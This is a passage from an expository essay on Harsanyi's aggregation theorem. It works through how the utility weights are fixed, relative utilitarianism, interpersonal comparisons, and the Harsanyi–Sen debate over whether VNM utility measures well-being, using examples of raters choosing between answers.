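This is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.3 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. Both weights include the same factor of 0.5, because the observer has an equal chance of being either person. The weights differ only because the observer judges that a ticket makes a difference of 0.6 to Ann's life and 1 to Bob's.

Acceptance determines how the observer ranks prospects within each life, but not how much one life's range matters compared with another's. A second observer could value Ann's ticket at 1.3 instead of 0.9, still satisfy every condition above, and arrive at equal weights of 0.5. The theorem therefore fixes the weights for a particular observer, who has already made the interpersonal comparisons.

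Harsanyi's 1953 version of the observer argument lacked the principle of acceptance. He mentioned the principle in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977. He thought the observer argument was more informative about morality than the aggregation theorem, but he valued the theorem for its weaker assumptions. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he did not let the choosers use probabilities and had them make the worst position as good as possible. Without probabilities, step 4 cannot take an average, so the argument no longer yields a weighted sum.

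### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights without an observer. It scales each person's utilities so that their worst option is at 0 and their best is at 1, then adds the results. Doubling rater 2's numbers therefore has no effect after scaling. If A and B are the only possible answers and the two raters disagree, each answer gets 1 from one rater and 0 from the other, so they tie. With two answers and more raters, relative utilitarianism is a majority vote.

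Edi Karni (1998), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens (1999) and Uzi Segal (2000) each derived relative utilitarianism from axioms. Karni kept Harsanyi's single set of preferences and added a condition on conflicts between two people. Dhillon and Mertens looked for a rule that covers every possible set of preferences. Segal studied lotteries over ways of dividing resources, where the amounts available can change.

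Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a derivation that stays close to Harsanyi's theorem. They measure the strength of a person's preference between two prospects as a difference in chances of that person's best outcome. If Ann finds one prospect as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome and another as good as a 50% chance, with her worst outcome otherwise in both cases, the strength of her preference is 0.3. Their added axiom requires society to be indifferent between two prospects when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

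To see why the weights are equal, suppose Ann prefers the first prospect by 0.3 and Bob prefers the second by 0.3. Switching from the first to the second lowers the sum by 0.3 times Ann's weight and raises it by 0.3 times Bob's. Society is indifferent between the two prospects, so Ann and Bob have equal weights. The independent prospects condition lets us construct such a conflict for any two people, so everyone has the same weight.

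Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, "even if they do not". Someone who finds every answer about equally good gets the same range, from 0 to 1, as someone for whom a bad answer would be a disaster. Karni and Weymark appeal to Lionel Robbins, a sceptic about interpersonal comparisons, who wrote that equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

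### Two theorems about the menu

People's best and worst options depend on which options we count. Peitler and Schlag prove one theorem for scaling over the menu (the options society can choose now) and another for scaling over every possible option. They start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They require society to rank prospects by expected utility and to satisfy strong Pareto. They also require anonymity: if people exchange preferences with one another, society's ranking stays the same. Two further conditions from Arrow's framework then make the requirements impossible to satisfy together:

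- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of the options on the menu doesn't depend on what people think of options off the menu.
- Menu independence: taking an option off the menu doesn't change how society ranks the rest.

Peitler and Schlag relax one of these conditions at a time. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over that set, so nobody finds it better than all of them or worse than all of them. Their first theorem keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives but requires menu independence only when the options removed are comparable to those that remain. Society must then add utilities scaled over the menu. Their second theorem keeps menu independence but lets people's views of options off the menu count, as long as those options are not comparable to the rest. Society must then add utilities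 scaled over all possible options, the rule Dhillon and Mertens also derived. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

The proofs use symmetry to show that the weights are equal. For three people, the argument uses three options, each best for a different person and worst for the other two, so their scaled utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The axioms imply that society is indifferent between these options, so the three weights are equal. They stay equal when more options are added, as long as none falls outside anyone's existing range of utilities.

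A case that Peitler and Schlag borrow from the economist David Pearce shows how much the two rules can differ. Four of five kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. If x and y are the only options, menu scaling gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so x is chosen. If we also count possible options in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and y has the higher total. Peitler and Schlag use the case to argue against the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It counts just as much against the rule in their first theorem, which keeps that condition.

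### What an extra option can do

Using more options also has a drawback. Suppose raters 1 and 2 prefer A to B, while rater 3 prefers B to A. With only these two options, A wins by 2 to 1. Now suppose there is a third answer, C. For raters 1 and 2, the drop from A to C is ten times the drop from A to B. Rater 3 places C midway between A and B.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
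| A, before C is added | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, before C is added | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, with C included | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, with C included | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B now beats A by 2.8 to 2, although no rater has changed their preferences over A, B or gambles between them. C comes last by a wide margin and affects the result only by stretching the scales of raters 1 and 2, which shrinks their preference for A over B from 1 to 0.1. Rater 3's scale stays the same because rater 3 is indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B. C is not a comparable option, because no gamble over A and B is as bad as C for raters 1 and 2.

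Under menu scaling, the reversal happens when we add C to the menu. If we scale over all possible options instead, C counts even when nobody could choose it, and someone has to decide which options are possible. Peitler and Schlag discuss a related rule by the economist Yves Sprumont, which scales utilities over a reference set that the planner supplies. They warn that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking a suitable set. Their own second rule leaves less room for this, but a developer who lists the possible answers could still change which one wins by including a very bad answer.

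A defender of the scaling can reply that C shows the gap between A and B is small for raters 1 and 2 compared with what else could happen to them, just as the children's deaths put the extra toy in perspective. But C doesn't show that their gap is small compared with rater 3's. To conclude that, we have to assume that the drop from A to C matters as much to rater 1 as the drop from B to A matters to rater 3. Rater 3 may instead have milder feelings about all three answers.

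### Does the theorem need interpersonal comparisons?

These proposals all bring in comparisons from outside the theorem. Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's assumptions already contain some.

John Broome argued in 1987 that the possibility of interpersonal comparisons "is simply an assumption of the theorem". Mongin traces the argument to completeness. A society with a complete ranking must rank even pairs of outcomes where Ann does better in one and Bob in the other. Ranking such a pair already means weighing her gain against his. Broome doesn't think this makes the theorem circular, because the assumptions contain only the general possibility of comparison, and the theorem adds that society must make comparisons in the utilitarian way, at fixed rates. Mongin agrees that comparisons are hidden somewhere in the premises, but doubts that completeness alone is responsible. A society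 that could make only some comparisons would need a consistent ranking but not a complete one.

Richard Jeffrey had taken a different view in 1971. He claimed that we can use the theorem to derive the comparisons from everyone's own rankings and a social ranking that we judge to be fair. If a fair society prefers B to A in the two-rater example, then rater 2's gain must be larger than rater 1's loss. This inference depends on the social ranking being fair, since a society that preferred B because rater 2 was rich or well connected could have the same weights. Karni and Weymark add that we can interpret the ratio of two weights as the rate at which society converts one person's utility into another's only after we have chosen a scale for each of them, and that choice needs its own justification.

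Harsanyi denied that the theorem depended on comparing people's utilities. He drew an analogy with probability, where a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when there is too little evidence to do so objectively. He thought a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if they compared people's utilities.

Jacob Nebel defends Harsanyi in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) by treating the weights as constants with units instead of as pure numbers. A builder can't add metres of timber to kilograms of nails, but can add their costs, because a price per metre and a price per kilogram turn both into money. On this reading, Ann's weight turns units of her utility into units of social utility, and Bob's does the same for his, so nobody has to say whether a unit of hers is larger than a unit of his. If we double the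 numbers on Bob's scale, his weight halves, just as the price per half-kilogram is half the price per kilogram.

Nebel's reading explains how the formula can make sense without comparisons, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't yet have a social ranking and wants to derive one from the formula. Unlike the builder, who can look up the prices, the developer with two raters has nowhere to look up the weights.

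### A common unit

Economists often use money as the common unit. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. A government could force it to charge everyone the same price, which would be $30. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. The table gives it in dollars, and then on a scale from 0 (the price is so high that nobody buys) to 1 (the price equals the cost of production, which is zero here).

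| | Separate prices | One price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Each student, scaled | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Each adult, scaled | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Measured in dollars, the single price is better. On the 0-to-1 scale, separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults, and the single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of buyers. Peitler and Schlag object to adding up dollars because they see no special reason to measure gains in money. In their model with two goods, measuring everyone's gains in the other good instead of money can reverse the result.

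Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise the idea of a common measure in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They look for a change to outcomes that everyone considers an improvement and that can be made in larger or smaller amounts, such as adding money. They define a set of utilities as interpersonally comparable if some such change raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever it is made. For gambles, the change can be a shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

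To apply this to the two raters, we add a useless answer D, which both like least. Rater 1's utilities are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for D. Rater 2's are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.6 for D. Both raters gain when probability moves from D to either A or B, so either shift can serve as the unit.

| Unit | Rater 1's gain per unit | Rater 2's gain per unit | Rater 1's preference for A, in units | Rater 2's preference for B, in units | Winner |
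| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving from D to A | 2 | 0.6 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 | B |
| Moving from D to B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 | A |

Once we have chosen a unit, doubling rater 2's numbers makes no difference, because it doubles both the gain per unit and the preference we are measuring. But the winner depends on which of the two units we choose. Caradonna and Raines attribute the indeterminacy of Harsanyi's weights to the fact that there are usually many valid units, each giving different weights. They accept that choosing a unit takes further economic or normative considerations.

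Their approach does narrow the choice of common unit. They consider gambles over money prizes, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding the comparable utilities amounts to relative utilitarianism. If the unit is instead the same percentage increase in the chance of every prize except the worst, society must maximise the product of people's expected utilities, a rule known as the Nash product. When preferences are diverse enough, the only possible common units are these two and combinations of them. The Nash product falls outside Harsanyi's theorem, because a society that maximises it does not rank prospects by expected utility.

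Sometimes no common unit exists. If A and B are the only answers, any shift of probability that pleases rater 1 displeases rater 2, leaving nothing to measure both raters' preferences against.

### Keeping the weights when preferences change

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile (one list of everyone's utility functions), so it allows the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences do. Amartya Sen objected to this in 1986. He argued that a derivation of utilitarianism needs weights "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated", and preferably all equal to 1. If the weights can change with every profile, the formula isn't really a utilitarian rule.

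Mongin answered in 1994 with a multi-profile version of the theorem. He studied a rule that produces a social ranking for every possible profile of individual utilities, rather than a single social ranking. He kept Pareto indifference and the expected utility conditions, and added a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone's utilities for two prospects are the same in two profiles, society ranks those prospects the same way in both. If there are at least three outcomes, the rule must use the same weights for every profile.

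1. Suppose x and y give the raters utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 0.6) in one profile, while two other prospects give them the same numbers in another profile. Mongin constructs further profiles in which the old and new prospects have equal utilities for everyone. Pareto indifference lets him substitute one for the other, and independence carries the ranking across profiles. Society must therefore treat both pairs alike.
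2. Only the lists of utility numbers matter, then, and not which prospects they belong to. One ranking of such lists covers every profile.
3. This ranking inherits independence and continuity from society's rankings of prospects.
4. A ranking of lists of numbers that satisfies these conditions has to be a weighted sum, with weights that are unique up to a common multiple.

Adding anonymity makes the weights equal if society also satisfies strong Pareto. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, the two people must have the same weight. Mongin could not have stated this condition for a single profile, because it concerns what happens when people exchange utility functions.

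d'Aspremont and Mongin later found a version closer to Harsanyi's. They hold everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the VNM utilities that represent them, so rater 2's original and doubled scales count as two profiles. With suitable conditions on how society treats these profiles, they again obtain fixed weights, and equal ones under anonymity.

These results answer Sen's complaint about changing weights, but they treat the utility numbers as meaningful from the start. In the multi-profile setting, a rule with equal weights chooses A when rater 2's utility for B is 0.6 and B when it is 1.2. This makes sense only if the larger number represents a larger gain. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe the standard way to make such assumptions explicit by listing the changes to the utility numbers that must not affect society's ranking. If units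 are comparable across people but levels are not, the ranking must stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, and when a separate constant is added to each person's. Mongin showed that, once step 1 holds, this requirement is equivalent to the independence condition on society's ranking.

We might also want society's preferences to stay the same when only one rater's unit changes, since doubling rater 2's numbers doesn't change rater 2's preferences. No sum that gives both raters a positive weight meets this condition, as the two-rater example shows. Mongin proved that under strong Pareto and his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only rules that meet it are dictatorships, in which society always follows one person's strict preferences. Sen had proved a similar result in 1970.

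Karni and Weymark dispute Mongin's claim that equal weights require many profiles. Their axiom gives equal weights within a single profile, and if society applies it to each profile in turn, the weights are always equal on the 0-to-1 scales. They still have to assume that those scales are comparable, and answer C can still reverse the ranking of A and B by stretching two raters' scales. Mongin's rule avoids that problem because it starts from fixed utility numbers, but it provides no way to find those numbers.

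## Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Suppose we have settled the weights, so that social utility is the plain sum of everyone's VNM utilities in a common unit. A utilitarian adds up people's well-being, whereas VNM utilities represent how people rank prospects. The two sums are certain to rank outcomes alike only if utility is a linear function of well-being, meaning that utility equals well-being times a positive number, plus a constant.

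Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism. The economist Paul Samuelson agreed, and called Harsanyi's results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism". Amartya Sen disagreed in a series of papers in the 1970s and 1980s, and John Weymark sided with Sen in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Greaves, who defends Harsanyi, concedes that Sen and Weymark's view now appears to be dominant.

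### Adding the wrong numbers

Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) presents the objection as a conversation about two outcomes, x and y. One speaker judges how much welfare two people would have in each, and prefers x because welfare is more equal there. This speaker also obeys the expected utility axioms. The other speaker, whose view resembles Harsanyi's, objects that y contains more total welfare, so anyone who obeys the axioms must choose it.

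| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare in x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Welfare in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| VNM utility in x | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| VNM utility in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The reply is that the theorem concerns the VNM utilities in the last two rows, and their sum is larger in x. The Sunday speaker therefore satisfies every axiom and still chooses x, which has less total welfare. The questioner is relieved that the speaker is at least a utilitarian about VNM utilities, but the speaker answers that this is little to be glad about.

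The table shows that the speaker is averse to risk. A welfare level of 5 has a VNM utility of 7, so the speaker considers it as good as a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0. That gamble has an expected welfare of 7, so the speaker would give up 2 units of expected welfare to avoid the risk. The utilities in Sen's conversation come from one person's moral judgements about everybody's position, as in Harsanyi's observer argument. The aggregation theorem instead takes them from each individual's own ranking, so the example carries over only if the two people themselves dislike risks to their welfare.

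Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simpler case. Two people could have well-being of 5 each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Each person's utility depends in the same way on their well-being, $w$. Under the theorem, we add these utilities.

| Utility | Sum for (5, 5) | Sum for (10, 0) | Better outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2w + 3$ | 26 | 26 | Equally good |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 4.47 | 3.16 | (5, 5) |
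| $w^2$ | 50 | 100 | (10, 0) |

If utility is linear in well-being, the theorem gives the utilitarian answer. If utility is the square root of well-being, raising someone from 0 to 5 adds 2.24 to the sum, while raising someone from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93. A gain then counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so the theorem leads to prioritarianism. If utility is the square of well-being, the theorem favours people who are already better off.

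The planner in the earlier example also added square roots, but they were square roots of people's VNM utilities, and the planner ended up overriding a coin toss that everyone preferred. Here the VNM utilities are themselves the square roots of well-being. A sure well-being of 5 gives each person an expected utility of 2.24, while an even chance of 10 or 0 gives 1.58, so everyone prefers the sure 5 and the planner agrees. In 1975 Harsanyi accused Sen of making the earlier planner's mistake. Sen replied that he had never proposed such a thing, and that it would have been "grotesque".

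### What a gamble can reveal

It is tempting to think that people's gambles show how much they value things. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. Their VNM utility $U$ then satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0) > U(500)$$

which we can rearrange as

$$U(1000) - U(500) > U(500) - U(0)$$

This example comes from Mongin and Pivato, who point out that the second line only restates the first, which is about a gamble. The second line looks like a statement about intensity, that the second $500 matters more to this person than the first $500.

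Suppose someone is indifferent between the gamble and the sure $500, and we give them utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $500 and $1,000. We could also score every prospect by the cube of its expected utility. Cubing doesn't change the order of any two numbers, so the new scores represent the same preferences, and the gamble and the sure $500 both score 1. But the first $500 now adds 1 to the score and the second adds 7. All we lose is the ability to find a gamble's score by averaging the scores of its outcomes. VNM utilities are special because they allow that averaging, but nothing in the axioms implies that they therefore measure well-being. Weymark bases his version of the objection on this point, and in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he summarises it as the claim that expected utility theory is only about order, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs differences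 in utility to be meaningful.

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, describes a VNM utility as a mixture of two things: how much welfare a person gets from each outcome, and how they feel about risks to their welfare. Many mixtures produce the same choices. Suppose someone's VNM utility is the square root of their money, so that they are indifferent between $25 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Here are four explanations:

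| Welfare from $m$ dollars | Welfare from $25 | Expected welfare of the gamble | Attitude to risks to welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $m$ | 25 | 50 | Averse |
| $m^{3/4}$ | 11.2 | 15.8 | Slightly averse |
| $\sqrt{m}$ | 5 | 5 | Neutral |
| $m^2$ | 625 | 5,000 | Strongly averse |

Each explanation predicts the same choice between any two gambles over money. Harsanyi always assumed the third, in which people avoid risk only because extra money does them less and less good. The theorem implies that we should add the square roots of people's money in all four cases, but the result is a sum of welfare only in the third.

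None of this proves that Harsanyi was wrong about well-being. Mongin and Pivato distinguish the logical claim that VNM utility might not measure welfare from the factual claim that it does not, and they accuse the harshest critics of inferring the second from the first. But the logical claim alone leaves a gap in the argument for utilitarianism, and Harsanyi's defenders need a further premise connecting utility with well-being to close it.

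### The camouflage reply

Harsanyi didn't think there was a gap. In his 1977 rejoinder he said Sen would always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of VNM utilities, as a good utilitarian does, but refused to call those utilities welfare. Harsanyi could not see the point of this "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen answered that the theorem yielded "only linearity", and in 1986 he complained that it contained "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take Sen's 1986 remark as the key to the dispute.

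The rejoinder is fair only if VNM utility is the only scale of well-being. If there is another, then Sen's Sunday speaker really does give up 3 units of total welfare for a more equal distribution, which a utilitarian would refuse to do.

Greaves suggests that the two men relied on different ideas of what makes a concept meaningful. Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a quantity has no meaning without a procedure for measuring it. Choices between gambles provide one, and he knew of no other. Sen thought we could grasp amounts of welfare directly. When his questioner asks what the welfare numbers stand for, since they don't show up in behaviour, the answer is that they reflect introspection.

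She rejects both positions. A physicist can't define mass by a measuring procedure without also using ideas such as force, so the operationalist's test would make Newtonian mechanics meaningless. But a feeling of understanding isn't enough to make a term meaningful either. If someone wonders whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, they can't give the question a meaning by consulting their intuitions about blorgness. Sen needs to show that his welfare numbers, unlike blorgness, are meaningful.

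### Measuring well-being without gambles

Utility can be the square root of well-being only if well-being has a scale that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk collect six ways of constructing such a scale, each with its own assumption. All six assign 0 to a neutral state.

| Method | How it assigns a number to a state | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time trade-off | 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in a good state | Well-being adds up over time |
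| Just-noticeable differences | The number of steps in pleasure that a person could just detect on the way up from zero | Well-being is pleasure, and every detectable step is the same size for everyone |
| Physiology | The level of some hormone or rate of nerve firing | Well-being is pleasure, and pleasure is that physical quantity |
| Goods trade-off | The units of pleasure that would be equally good for someone with no achievements | Each kind of good contributes separately |
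| Person trade-off | 1/n if raising n people to it is as good as raising one person to a good state | Moral value is the sum of well-being |
| Ranking of changes | 1/2 if moving from neutral to it is as good as moving from it to a good state | People can rank changes as well as outcomes |

Health economists use versions of the time trade-off, which can make the objection concrete. Suppose Ann thinks that two years in chronic pain are as good as one year in full health. The time trade-off then gives chronic pain a value of 0.5. Suppose she also thinks that chronic pain for sure is as good as a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of the neutral state. Her VNM utility for chronic pain is then 0.7, close to the square root of 0.5. If Bob is like her, the sum of their utilities is 1.4 when both are in pain, and 1 when one is in full health and the other is in the neutral state. The sum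 of their well-being is 1 in both cases.

A defender of Harsanyi can object to the scale, because the time trade-off assumes that the second year in pain is worth as much to Ann as the first. If it is worth less, a single year is worth more than half of the two-year total. It might be worth 0.7, in which case Ann is neutral about risks to her well-being after all.

Most of the other methods have similar problems. Counting detectable steps implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. Greaves adds that the number of steps may not match differences in well-being, since there could be many more steps between two states high on the scale than between two lower states that we would judge to be about as far apart in well-being. The person trade-off can't support either side, because it already assumes that we should add up well-being across people.

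Rankings of changes from one outcome to another require the fewest assumptions. If someone's rankings are consistent enough, we can keep halving the distance between two outcomes to find others worth 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, without mentioning probability or assuming that well-being is pleasure. This comes closest to what Sen's speaker claims to know by introspection. But as Dietrich notes, people's choices don't fully reveal how they rank changes, so we would have to rely on what they tell us or on a planner's opinion. A follower of Harsanyi could also ask what people have in mind when they judge two such changes to be equal, if they aren't imagining an even gamble between going up and going down.

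Dietrich tries to recover welfare from rankings of prospects alone, which is the evidence Harsanyi accepted. He assumes that a person's attitude to risks to welfare stays constant as they become better off. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for sure, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4 for sure. This condition leaves open the zero and unit of the welfare scale, which are also open for VNM utility, and the degree of risk aversion, which takes further assumptions to fix. Unless the person is risk-neutral about welfare, welfare is not a linear function of VNM utility. On Dietrich's measure of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

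### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The most direct premise for closing the gap between the theorem and utilitarianism comes from the philosopher John Broome, who calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. Broome named it after Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that people should maximise their expected welfare rather than their expected money.

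If the hypothesis is true, well-being has the averaging feature that distinguishes VNM utilities from other numbers. Any two scales that have this feature and represent the same ranking are linear functions of each other, so utility is a linear function of well-being. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of well-being, and impartiality makes the weights equal.

Broome admits that the hypothesis seems implausible at first. It implies that a good life for sure is no better for anyone than a gamble with even odds of a life twice as good or one with no well-being at all. Many people would think it sensible to refuse the gamble. The hypothesis applies to amounts of well-being that already account for any way in which the second half of a wonderful life adds less than the first, so they can't give that as their reason for refusing.

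Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend neutrality indirectly. They suggest that since impartiality and Harsanyi's assumptions allow only one attitude to risks to well-being, neutrality stands out for its symmetry, and any particular degree of caution would look arbitrary beside it. This is a rather thin argument for such a strong conclusion. A reader who can't believe in a single shared attitude has as much reason to doubt one of the premises that led to it as to accept neutrality.

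Broome also has a more modest use for the hypothesis. He doubts that we have any clear intuitive idea of how much better one outcome is than another, and suggests adopting the hypothesis as a definition. He compares a gamble to a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is as good for someone as an apple for sure, this is like a banana and a coconut in one pan balancing two apples in the other. We can then say that the banana is better than the apple by as much as the apple is better than the coconut.

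The comparison measures differences in well-being accurately only if the risk itself doesn't matter to the person. For someone who dislikes risks to their well-being, the gamble has a drawback that neither fruit has alone, so the banana must be better by more than the comparison suggests. In a 2005 paper, Weymark examined a related defence by Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. He conceded that they had noticed something about expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but found their proposal insufficient as a moral argument.

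### Is the dispute about words?

Greaves builds on the idea that VNM utility can define the scale of well-being, and argues that Sen and Weymark's criticism has no definite content. In her view, "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so there was no fact about whether VNM utility matched it.

She compares this to moving cubic boxes through doorways of different widths. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide depends on which meaning of "twice as big" someone chooses. If it means twice the side length, the doorway has to be twice as wide. If it means twice the face area, the doorway has to be only 1.41 times as wide, and if it means twice the volume, 1.26 times.

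Physicists had the same problem with the word "mass". Newton's followers thought that an object's momentum was its mass times its velocity, and that its mass didn't depend on its speed. In special relativity, rest mass is independent of speed and relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but no single quantity has both properties. A modern textbook that defines "mass" as rest mass makes a vague word precise. This definition doesn't report what Newton's followers meant, but it doesn't change the subject either. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi did the same for "well-being", and that his only fault was not saying so.

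What he achieved depends on what the word meant before he used it:

- If "well-being" already referred to a scale that matches VNM utility, he proved that weighted utilitarianism is true, granted his axioms.
- If it referred to a scale that doesn't match, he proved that weighted utilitarianism is false.
- If it was indeterminate between such scales, utilitarianism had no definite content, and he found a way of making it precise on which it comes out true.

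Greaves considers the second possibility the least plausible. She adopts a theory of meaning on which a word refers to whatever best fits the way people use it, with a preference for natural quantities over contrived ones. A count of nerve firings might be natural, but nothing guarantees that it tracks how much a change matters to a person. VNM utilities come from evaluations of prospects, so they must have some connection with what matters. The square root of a VNM utility has that connection too, but seems contrived. She describes the debate as "a semantic storm in a teacup" and presents her conclusion as tentative.

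The argument works well against physiological scales but less well against direct rankings of changes. Greaves says she knows of three ways to fix a scale without using VNM utility: counting steps in pleasure, measuring a physical quantity, and trading off the different dimensions of a good life. Her list doesn't include direct rankings of changes. Like rankings of gambles, these come from people's evaluations, so there is as much reason to think they track what matters.

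If she is right, the definition means that the theorem supports adding up only those numbers that come from rankings of prospects. A health service that scores Ann's chronic pain at 0.5 by the time trade-off can't cite Harsanyi as a reason to add up its scores, because his sum uses the number from her ranking of prospects, which is 0.7.

### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of well-being and try to meet it. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and has no view about risk. They then ask what happens if this utilitarian also ranks risky prospects in the way Harsanyi requires. Their main theorem has six assumptions.

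- The outcomes are allocations of goods to individuals, and a continuous path within the set connects any allocation to any other.
- Each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, with a continuous VNM utility.
- The utilitarian assigns each individual a continuous well-being function, on scales that make adding meaningful, and ranks certain outcomes by the sum.
- Individuals' well-being can vary independently, so that the possible combinations of levels fill out a region with as many dimensions as there are people.
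- Each individual ranks certain outcomes in the order of their own well-being. This leaves open whether their VNM utility is a linear function of it.
- The utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes has an extension to prospects that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

Anyone who ranks prospects by expected utility and respects Pareto indifference must rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of the utilitarian's own well-being functions, even if they have no prior commitment to utilitarianism. If they also respect strong Pareto, the weights are positive but possibly unequal. A second version of the theorem covers outcomes of any kind, not only those described in terms of goods, provided that the independent prospects condition holds.

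For two people the proof runs as follows.

1. Ann's VNM utility and her well-being put certain outcomes in the same order. Her utility is therefore some increasing function of her well-being, $f_A(w_A)$. Bob's is $f_B(w_B)$.
2. The extended utilitarian ranking satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. Its social utility is therefore $b_A f_A(w_A) + b_B f_B(w_B)$ plus a constant.
3. For certain outcomes, this ranking follows the total $w_A + w_B$. Outcomes with the same total must have the same social utility.
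4. Now change the outcome so that Ann gains one unit of well-being and Bob loses one. The total stays the same, so the weighted rise in Ann's utility equals the weighted fall in Bob's. If we repeat the change with Ann starting from the same level and Bob from a different one, the rise in Ann's utility is as before, so the fall in Bob's must be too. A unit of well-being therefore makes the same difference to Bob's utility wherever he starts. The same holds for Ann and for changes of any size, so both functions are straight lines.
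5. VNM utilities are therefore linear functions of well-being, and Harsanyi's theorem turns any other social ranking that meets his conditions into a weighted sum of well-being.

The sixth assumption excludes Sen's case. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their well-being. Each is then indifferent between 2.5 for sure and an even chance of 10 or 0, since half the square root of 10 is the square root of 2.5. Pareto indifference therefore requires society to be indifferent between (2.5, 2.5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). But a utilitarian ranks both results of the toss, which total 10, above the equal outcome, which totals 5. A utilitarian who follows expected utility must therefore rank the toss higher. So the utilitarian ranking lacks the extension that the sixth assumption requires.

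Fleurbaey and Mongin stress that their assumptions make utility linear in well-being only when all are combined. This improves on earlier proposals, which simply added an axiom linking gambles to differences in well-being. They see only two ways to resist their conclusion. One is to declare the sixth assumption irrelevant to utilitarianism, which they think Harsanyi could not consistently do. The other is to deny that society should obey the expected utility axioms or the Pareto principle.

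Sen's Sunday speaker obeys all of Harsanyi's conditions and prefers the outcome with less total welfare. For the speaker, the coin toss is a reason to give up utilitarianism, because it shows that a utilitarian can't obey the conditions when people dislike risks to their welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin have proved that if a utilitarian can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, then everyone who satisfies them is a weighted utilitarian. Their proof answers the objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, which is all they claim for it. It gives no reason to think that a utilitarian can satisfy the conditions.

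Commenting on an unpublished version of the paper, Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no scale of its own, then the utilitarian's well-being functions are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". Her objection and the Sunday speaker's can't both be right, because the speaker's depends on those functions having a meaning.

### Risk and inequality

Both sides can accept a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on how we measure well-being. Take any scale that puts outcomes in the right order for each person. Harsanyi's assumptions still imply that society ranks certain outcomes by a sum in which each person's well-being enters through some increasing function:

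$$f_1(w_1) + f_2(w_2) + \dots + f_n(w_n)$$

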